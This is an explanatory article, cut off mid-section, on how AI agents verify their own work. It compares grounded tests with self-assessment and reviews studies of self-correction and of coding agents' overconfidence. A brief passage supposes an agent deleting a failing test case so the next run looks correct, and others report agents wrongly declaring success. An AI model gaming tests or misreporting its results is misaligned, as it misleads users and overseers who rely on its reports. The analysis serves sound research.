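# How AI agents check their own work: testing by action compared with self-assessment

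## What it means for an agent to check its work by acting

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take actions over several steps, and sees the result of each action. Agents write software, query databases and operate laboratory instruments, often for long stretches without a person watching, so it matters whether they can tell when their own work is wrong. An agent can check its work in broadly two ways. It can reread its answer and reason about it, or it can take an action whose outcome depends on whether the answer is right.

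Suppose a user with a list of birthdays asks an agent for a function that turns text such as "29 February" into a date. The agent writes five lines of Python that call the language's standard date parser. If it rereads the code, it finds nothing wrong, because the day and month are in the right order and thousands of programs contain similar code. If it runs the function on "29 February", the program stops with an error. For many years Python's parser filled in 1900 when the text gave no year, and 1900 was not a leap year, so the date did not exist. Developers were discussing this problem on Python's bug tracker (2016) on 29 February of that year. To find the fault by rereading, the agent would have to know about the default year and think of it. It can find the fault without that knowledge by running the function, provided it tests that date.

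Running the function is a grounded check, which is a test of a conclusion whose result comes from something outside the model, such as a program run, a database reply or a measurement. Rereading is self-assessment, in which a model judges its own output by reading and reasoning alone. The verifier is whatever judges an answer, and it can be a program, a model, an instrument or a person. It judges a candidate, which is a complete proposed solution that has not yet been accepted. A verifier can err by accepting a wrong candidate, called a false pass, or by rejecting a correct one, called a false alarm.

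To check its work by acting, an agent needs a specification, a statement of what counts as correct. Running the function shows what it does, but whether that is a fault depends on what the user wanted. The user with the birthday list never said what should happen to 29 February. For another list, such as delivery dates in 2027, an error would be the correct result, because 2027 has no 29 February.

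In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe an agent as a model that acts on an environment from inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions. They argue that verification should compare the observed state of the environment with the user's objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute.

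### Sutton's verification principle

The idea is older than language models. Richard Sutton proposed in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score, its reward. He argued mostly on practical grounds that if a system cannot tell whether it is working properly, a person has to, which limits the system to what people can monitor and understand. His main target was CYC, a large database of common-sense facts that people entered and maintained by hand. Such a system can store the sentence "birds have wings" but cannot find out whether it is true.

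Sutton's examples of success came from games. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't need programmers to tell it which moves to make, because it searched ahead to the positions each move could lead to. But the search could not reach the end of the game, so Deep Blue scored the positions where it stopped, using a function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function. An agent that runs a test is usually more like Deep Blue, because it checks its work with a test that it has not checked.

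In a companion note from the day before, Sutton (2001) explains why it is hard to give an agent the means to verify what it knows. It is easy to write down "there is a book on the table" but very complicated to express even part of what would verify it, such as what a robot would see and feel when picking the book up. Similarly, "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is one line of knowledge, but testing it takes working routines for finding the stairs, going down them and recognising a lunchroom.

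The note also distinguishes a procedure from its verifier. A robot may have a complete routine for reaching the lunchroom, built from real sensation and movement, but no test of whether it has arrived. It may label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and keep labelling the same things doorways. Sutton's remedy for chairs was to give the robot a way to try sitting and measure whether that worked, so it could correct its own chair detector. Acting and checking are easy to confuse in present-day agents too, because an agent can run forty commands on the way to an answer even if none of them would have given a different result had the answer been wrong.

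Sutton has since applied the argument to language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that these models are a good starting point for systems that later learn from experience. Sutton disagreed. He argued that a starting belief has to be about something, and that a model that has learned to say what people say has no "ground truth" to compare its belief with. A system that predicts the result of its own action does, he said, because it can compare the prediction with what happens. Patel objected that models sometimes abandon a bad approach halfway through a maths problem. Sutton replied that nothing in the model changes as a result of what happens to it.

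In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply the same distinction to training. They use the term human prejudgement for an expert's rating of a proposed action before anyone has tried it, whereas grounded rewards come from the action's consequences. People can supply either kind of feedback. For example, a cook's opinion of a cake recipe is prejudgement, but a report from someone who has eaten the cake is grounded. They expect an agent trained without any grounding to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

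Agents that run tests have answered part of this criticism, as Sutton acknowledges. In a talk covered by The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* in June 2026, Sutton described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and said that evaluation is the main thing pure generative AI lacks. Sutton exempted AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs for a program to check, and the coding agent Claude Code. The remaining criticism is about what keeps a system's knowledge correct. On Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that people correct a language model in the last stages of training and then freeze it. That seems right about most agents. An agent that tests its function with the date 29 February has verified one conclusion, but unless somebody trains the model on the result,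 it will have the same blind spot on the next task.

### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and Wei predicts that AI will master everything that is both solvable and easy to check. Verifiable here means that

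- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- a machine can check many at the same time
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases makes a program almost as easy to check, even when the code would be tedious to read.

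Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. Wei also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular without the first four properties. This weakens the argument somewhat, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The mechanism is still plausible, because a system learns faster when it gets quick and accurate feedback on each attempt.

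Wei's exceptions, tasks that are at least as hard to check as to do, matter as much for agents as the rule does. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but learning whether it is good for the general population would take years. An agent with a task like the diet one cannot run the real test before it has to answer. It can use self-assessment instead, or it can measure something quicker, such as weight loss over two weeks. That measurement is a grounded check, but it tests a different claim.

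Some easily verified answers can be checked without acting, as when a careful reader checks a sudoku grid. A model may also be better at recognising good answers than at producing them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. A later section discusses how far training can rely on this gap.

### Where judgment comes back in

Only part of a grounded check comes from outside the model. The model still chooses the test, runs it and interprets the output, and self-assessment can re-enter at any of these steps. An agent that forgot about leap years when it wrote the birthday function may well forget them again when it picks test dates, and test only dates that pass, such as 1 January and 15 June. An agent that does think of 29 February may test it in a separate line of code that includes a year, which doesn't trigger the bug. An agent that sees the error message may think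 the function is correctly rejecting an impossible date, and report success.

The first of these problems is a correlated error, a mistake that the check shares with the work because both have the same source. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in self-assessment in *Verification Mirage*. They gave six small open models questions about medical images, then asked each model, in a fresh context, whether a proposed answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for each model's general leniency and for how persuasive each model's errors were. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again helped little. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated or agreed with the error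 in 79.0% of cases.

Jin and colleagues got better results by splitting the check into stages. The model first identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A fresh copy of the model then looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and the observation it records determines the verdict. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer. The procedure is still self-assessment because the same model does all the looking, so if the model cannot make out a feature in the image, the fresh copy will miss it too.

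Having another model check the work removes only some of the overlap between the agent's errors and the checker's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's candidates is correct, and that a check passes correct candidates at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. The false-pass rate is then $b$, and the false-alarm rate is $1-a$. Of all candidates, a share $pa$ is correct and passes, and a share $(1-p)b$ is wrong and passes, so

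$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Suppose 40% of candidates are correct ($p=0.4$), and the check passes 90% of correct candidates ($a=0.9$) and 40% of wrong ones ($b=0.4$). Out of 100 candidates, 36 of the 40 correct ones pass, and so do 24 of the 60 wrong ones. A candidate that passes therefore has a 0.60 chance of being right. A failure is much stronger evidence, because 36 of the 40 candidates that fail are wrong. These pass rates are close to those reported in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents working at a command line passed 90% of their correct candidates and detected 61% of their wrong ones. In that study, 52% of passes were correct.

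False passes lower the figure much more than false alarms do here. Removing every false alarm, so that $a=1$, raises it only from 0.60 to 0.625, while cutting the false-pass rate $b$ from 0.4 to 0.1 raises it to 0.86.

How much a second check helps depends on how many of the first check's errors it repeats. After one pass, the share of correct candidates is 0.60, which replaces $p$ in the calculation for the second check. An independent second check with the same rates raises the share to 0.77. If the second check repeats all of the first one's errors, it passes the same candidates again and the share stays at 0.60. Most real cases probably lie between these two. For example, if the second check passes eight in ten of the wrong candidates that passed the first, and nine in ten of the correct ones, doubling the work raises the share only to 0.63.

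A similar loss occurs when one verifier grades many answers to the same question, as in training. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors within a group of eight answers. The eight answers therefore give about as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent answers would, by the usual formula for correlated samples, $8/(1+7\times0.53)$.

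If the agent uses the original check on a harder task, with $p=0.1$, then of 100 candidates, nine of the ten correct ones pass and so do 36 of the 90 wrong ones. The chance that a passing candidate is right falls to 0.20. Someone who has learned to trust the check on easy tasks will be wrong to trust it here.

The rate $b$ also depends on the model being checked. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 language models judged the answers of 15 others. The judges accepted wrong answers more often when they came from stronger models, because the reasoning was more consistent and had fewer surface slips. A better model therefore raises $p$ and may also raise $b$, at least where the verifier works by reading.

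### Why retrying has a ceiling

An agent with a check that is easy to run can keep producing candidates until one passes. If each attempt is independent and has the same $p$, the same formula gives the chance that the first candidate to pass is correct, however many attempts came before it. Retrying makes it more likely that some candidate passes, but with the numbers above, the chance that the passing candidate is correct stays at 0.60.

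*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined incorrect programs that pass their tests, using two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The study accepted a program if it passed the unit tests supplied with the collection, which compare a function's output with the expected output. It then used much larger hidden test sets to judge whether the program was correct. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also removed their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced these false passes at higher rates, and many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited retries.

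Because tasks differ in difficulty, retrying can eventually make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. Most tasks that need a second attempt are hard, so a pass then is correct only 58% of the time, and on the third attempt 42%. One attempt per task yields right answers on 56% of tasks and accepted wrong answers on 11%. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 72% and 28%. If an accepted wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even when computing is free.

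Their measurements are consistent with this. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, and at high enough penalties it was zero. False passes increased quickly with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, for reasons they could not identify. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve.

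The ceiling disappears only when $b=0$, which means the verifier never passes an answer that violates the stated specification. Such a verifier is called sound, and the standard example is a program that checks formal proofs. Every answer it passes is correct by that specification, however small $p$ is, and false alarms only lead to further attempts. The remaining risk is that the specification does not match what its author intended.

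### Four questions for every case

The following sections cover cases from puzzles to automated laboratories. Their error rates are not comparable, but the same four questions apply to all the cases.

- Who wrote the test? If the model that did the work also wrote the test, correlated errors are likely, and a pass is worth less than the check's average error rates suggest.
- What does the test leave untested? A set of dates without 29 February has a false-pass rate of 100% for this particular bug, whatever its rate for bugs in general.
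- Can the agent alter the evidence? An agent with permission to edit the test file can delete the date that fails, and the next run will look exactly like that of a correct program.
- Who interprets the result? The error message for 29 February means one thing to a reader who wants the function to handle every birthday and another to a model that has already concluded that its work is done.

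## Puzzles: a model marking its own answers, with and without an outside checker

Puzzles make it easy to compare self-assessment with an outside check, because a few lines of code can test whether a solution is right. Researchers did most of this work between 2023 and early 2025, on models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are now several generations old. They wanted to know whether a model could improve its answers just by criticising them.

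### The early hope

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same model write an answer, write feedback on it and then rewrite it, for up to four rounds and with no extra training. This worked very well on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. For example, the preference score for GPT-4's replies in a conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. The method did almost nothing on school maths problems, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. A model can make a reply more engaging without finding a mistake in it, but it has to find the mistake to correct a maths answer. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The gain in maths rose to five points or more when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

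Another of the large gains came from an unclear first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-feedback raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that only the feedback step clearly asked for all the concepts. When they put that requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

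In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write a short explanation of what went wrong after each failure and read it before trying again. They reported gains on household tasks in a text game, on questions about Wikipedia articles and on programming. But the agent needs some signal that it has failed, and much of that signal came from outside the model. For the Wikipedia questions, the experimenters' software compared each answer with the known one. In the text game, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks with the help of a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the agent wrote its own tests and ran them.

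Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. This is thin evidence, since eight percentage points is only four problems. They explain the drop to 52% by saying that without tests the agent couldn't tell when to stop and made harmful edits to its programs, which is plausible.

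### With and without an answer key

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the reported improvement depended on knowing the answers. They used questions from GSM8K (school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that need several facts). In one condition, the experimenters compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop once the answer was right. In the other, the model reviewed its answer and decided whether to change it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

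| Questions | Model | First answer | Revised with the key | One review without it | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

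When an answer key stops the model from revising right answers, its score cannot fall. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake.

Sometimes the review did work. One problem asked for the total cost of $2 gift bags, with 0.75 bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them would not come. GPT-3.5 first took off the missing quarter twice and answered $18. On review, it corrected the mistake and gave the right answer, $24.

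The wording of the request affected how much harm self-correction did. The prompt for that problem told the model to find problems with its answer, which presumes that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. After two rounds, its score had fallen by half a percentage point, or one question in 200, on both the maths and the everyday questions. Self-correction with a good prompt therefore didn't help that model, but it did little harm. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, got much worse with every prompt they tried.

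A related idea was to have several copies of a model debate the answer. On the maths problems, three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The debate used nine responses per problem. When Huang and colleagues instead generated nine independent answers and took the most common one, the score was 88.2%. So the debate probably beat a single answer because it produced more answers to choose between, and the criticism may even have lowered accuracy.

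### GPT-4 as its own marker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran the loop for longer and on harder problems. They avoided multiple-choice questions, because with $n$ options an agent needs at most $n-1$ rounds of "wrong, try again" to reach the right one, as long as it never repeats itself. (This may be part of why GPT-3.5 did so well on CommonSenseQA with the key.) They gave GPT-4 100 instances of each of four puzzles with many possible answers:

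- Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24
- graph colouring, where the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match
- Blocksworld, where the player plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with the names disguised.

GPT-4 proposes a solution, and a second prompt asks it to check that solution and explain any error. GPT-4 then tries again, given the criticism and the full history of earlier attempts, until it approves a solution or 15 rounds have passed. For comparison, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's check with a sound verifier. The verifier was a symbolic mathematics program for Game of 24, a loop over the connections for colouring, and a standard plan checker for the blocks. They varied how much feedback GPT-4 got from the verifier. In the simplest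 version, they gave it no feedback and repeated the original question until an answer passed. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error | 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
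| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-criticism lowered accuracy on three of the four puzzles, mainly because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate test on 500 colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. It accepted only 30 colourings, and 25 of those were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, the one puzzle where self-criticism helped, it rejected only 15.5% of correct plans.

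False alarms do little harm if an agent can always make another attempt of the same quality. Here GPT-4 had at most 15 rounds and made each new attempt in response to criticism that was often false, so it could throw away a correct colouring and then run out of rounds on worse ones.

One example has 14 points, numbered 0 to 13, with 17 connections and three colours. In GPT-4's first colouring, three pairs of connected points have the same colour: 9 and 11, 10 and 13, and 11 and 13. GPT-4's criticism of this colouring listed 9 and 11, missed the other two pairs, and added 0 and 3, which have the same colour but aren't connected.

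The second colouring had only one clash, between points 3 and 11, both in colour 2. Point 3 is connected to 8, 11 and 12, which have colours 3, 2 and 3, so GPT-4 could have solved the puzzle by changing point 3 to colour 1. Instead it criticised three other pairs (2 and 3, 7 and 11, 9 and 13), none of which is connected. A program that checks the 17 connections one at a time would have found the clash immediately. The third colouring had two clashes. GPT-4 found both, but also reported two more after misreading the colours of points 0 and 13. After 15 rounds of criticism, the final colouring still had two clashes.

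This was typical. Across the 500 colourings, GPT-4 invented a connection in 256 cases and misstated a point's colour in 107.

Perhaps the most surprising result is how little accurate criticism helped. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well as detailed feedback, and 25 did better on both puzzles and on Game of 24. Fresh attempts also take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. On these three puzzles, most of the benefit came from the verifier's verdict on whether an answer was correct. Blocksworld was an exception, with GPT-4 solving 87% when the verifier named the first faulty step, against 72% with 25 fresh attempts. Knowing where a plan first fails may let GPT-4 keep the steps before that point.

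Majority voting, which had worked well on school maths, barely helped here. With 15 answers it solved 6% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 14% of the colourings. A vote needs the right answer to be the most common one, but GPT-4 was usually wrong on these puzzles, and when it was right, the vote was split among many different right answers.

A sound verifier can have false alarms too. In one Game of 24 run with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4's third attempt was $(6/(1/4))\times 1$, which is correct. But the program rejected the reply as malformed because GPT-4 had put a sentence of explanation before the answer. GPT-4 needed several more attempts to produce an answer that passed.

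### The same models with tools

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answered a factual question, searched Google for evidence about its answer, and then revised it up to three times. In a control with the same prompt, the model wrote the "evidence" from memory. With search, ChatGPT's share of exactly correct answers rose from 51.8% to 62.0% on the AmbigNQ question set and from 32.7% to 40.3% on HotpotQA. Without search, the scores were 55.2% and 33.1%. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where search raised the score from 72.9% to 75.1% and a majority vote over ten answers reached 75.4%.

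Checking a fact by search still involves a lot of judgment. The model chooses what to search for, reads a short extract from the top page, and decides whether the extract contradicts the answer. Gou and colleagues also tried a version that used the answer key so that the model revised only wrong answers. That raised the AmbigNQ score from 62.0% to 69.6%, so even with search evidence the model lost several points by revising correct answers.

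The results on maths problems, where the tool was a Python interpreter, are less clear than the overall argument for tools suggests. ChatGPT wrote a program for each problem and then revised it. On GSM8K, revising with the program's output raised the score from 72.5% to 78.2%, but revising without it still raised the score to 77.0%. For an older model, text-davinci-003, the score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it. One likely reason for the small effect is that running a program reveals crashes but not necessarily wrong answers. If it prints 18 when the answer is 24, nothing in the output shows the mistake.

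Code with tests is different because the tests contain expected results. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models translate functions from C++ into Python, run them against ten tests and fix the failures. GPT-4's score rose from 77.3% to 90.4%. When it could only read the code and trace how it would run, its best score was 78.4%. But the same ten tests guided the repairs and decided the score, so this is close to correction with an answer key.

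Their second task, writing short Python functions from a description, is a fairer comparison. The model saw one of three tests, and the other two stayed hidden. GPT-4's score rose from 72.8% to 80.6% when it could run the visible test, and to 76.4% when it couldn't, so nearly half of the improvement was possible without running anything. Chen and colleagues still found both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overconfident in their first attempts when they had no test results.

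### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Self-correction requires both finding a mistake and fixing it, and Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured these two skills separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words or following objects as people swap them, and recorded the first mistake in each. In one, PaLM 2 was sorting "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, but the final answer included the word and was correct. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

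The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, identified the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, the only one judging its own work, scored 24.7% at best. Asking the models to examine each step separately made them more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question is another chance to raise a false alarm, which would also explain why more rounds of self-criticism can make results worse.

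In the repair test, PaLM 2 was given the true location of the mistake. It rewrote that step until the result differed, then continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. Starting again from a random step fixed 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

Calling this "repair" overstates it, because the model wasn't told what was wrong and only tried again from a better starting point. But it fits the puzzle results, where GPT-4 often produced a correct answer within 25 attempts and needed something else to pick it out. Tyen and colleagues estimated that, for most tasks, retrying would fix more answers than it spoiled once a checker could locate about 60% to 70% of mistakes. A small model they trained to find mistakes did better than the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but was still well below that level.

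### What training has changed

Some of GPT-4's failures came from asking it for a verdict without letting it reason first. When Stechly and colleagues had it reason step by step before judging a Game of 24 answer, its accuracy as a checker rose from 87.0% to 98.8%. The full loop then solved 32% of the puzzles, up from 3% and compared with 38% with a sound verifier, but it needed 17 times as much output. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colourings with step-by-step reasoning, and the loop solved none of the puzzles.

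Developers have since trained models to revise their work. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to improve on its first answer in a second attempt. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt than on its first, with no outside help during the test. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% before training. The bigger change was that it turned a right answer into a wrong one on only 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, something GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had needed the answer key for.

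*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* also tested a model that had learned by imitating pairs of attempts. This model was nearly as good as the one trained by reinforcement learning at repairing a fixed collection of broken programs, but it did worse than the untrained model at revising its own programs. This suggests that a model needs to practise on its own mistakes.

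The "reasoning models" that companies have released since late 2024 also learn by reinforcement to work through long chains of steps, and they often revise earlier ones. So it is no longer true in general that language models cannot correct their own reasoning. But this training usually relies on problems with known answers or on programs that can check them, so an outside checker is still involved during training. It is less certain how far the skill carries over to problems unlike those in training. The small models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images in 2026 still accepted most wrong answers. Models trained specifically to check mathematical proofs do better in their own field, while coding agents are still overconfident about their own patches.

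## Coding agents estimating whether their own patches are correct

A patch is a set of edits to a program's code. Coding agents write patches to fix bugs and add features, and researchers often grade these patches with SWE-bench. This is a collection of real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that the agent does not see. Agents submit a patch almost regardless of whether it works. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, every patch failed. Most users have no hidden tests, so it would help them if the agent could flag its doubtful patches.

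In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can estimate whether their own patches are correct. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose tasks change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read files, search the code and look through the project's history, but it could not run anything, so it relied on self-assessment alone.

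The estimates came at three stages. Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch.

### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates like these can be good or bad in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if, among all the patches rated at 80%, about 80% pass. They discriminate well if patches that pass get higher estimates than patches that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

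$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{pass}}>s_{\text{fail}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{pass}}=s_{\text{fail}}).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every success is rated above every failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Estimating a 35% chance of success for every GPT patch would be perfectly calibrated, because 35% of them passed, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the estimates wouldn't help anyone decide which patches to reject. Estimates of 99% for every good patch and 98% for every bad one would be terribly calibrated but much more useful, with an AUROC of 1. A user with a record of past results could learn to treat 98% as a failure, but no such correction could separate good patches from bad ones that got the same estimate.

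The table shows the average estimate in each condition, with the AUROC in brackets. The last column is for a version of the review in which the agent was told to look for bugs.

| Model | Patches that passed | Before the work | Finished patch | Finished patch, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
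| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models expected to succeed at least twice as often as they did. The bigger problem, reflected in the AUROCs, is that they were almost equally confident in finished patches that passed and those that failed. Across the three models, the standard review gave 72% of the failing patches an estimate of 70% or higher, so accepting every patch at or above 70% would produce a false-pass rate of 72%.

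The sample is small. Gemini had only 22 successes, and all but one of the reported 95% intervals for the AUROC have a lower bound of 0.5 or less. For example, the interval for the estimates Claude made before starting work runs from 0.49 to 0.78. The data therefore can't rule out a moderate ability to distinguish successes from failures, or establish which condition was best.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. Some of the "failures" may therefore have been correct patches, which would make the models look more overconfident and worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones than they were. Broken tasks probably don't explain all of the overconfidence. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had wrongly rejected a correct patch on every one,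 the models' success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below their average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%.

### How a plausible patch raises confidence

For every model, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the model had more information by then. The differences are well within the noise, but one task suggests how a patch could mislead its reviewer.

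The task was to add a new dark-mode policy to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%. It said the biggest risk was having to give the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without being able to look it up. The coding agent then wrote a patch that added the new option, restricted it to the right version of the Qt software library and translated it into engine settings. After reading the patch, the reviewer wrote that the "logic seems sound" and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

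The reviewer had no better way to check the setting's name than the first agent had. But the patch had to use some name, and once a plausible one was in the code, the reviewer treated it as settled. Kaddour and colleagues call this anchoring on surface plausibility.

Estimates made during the work had a different fault. For both models, they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a drop was not good evidence that a run was in trouble. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, ending below its true success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38 in failed ones. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have ended many runs that were going to succeed.

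Agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web also estimate their own correctness poorly halfway through, but much better at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 at the midpoint and rose to 0.85 with the final answer. They attribute the low early figures to changes of direction, since confidence in a line of search means little if the agent later abandons it. The final figure may be high because a web agent can often end on a page that matches every clue in the question. An agent that has only read a patch has no comparable evidence.

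### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

In the standard review, the agent looked at the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to find problems, such as unhandled cases and gaps, and report them before giving an estimate.

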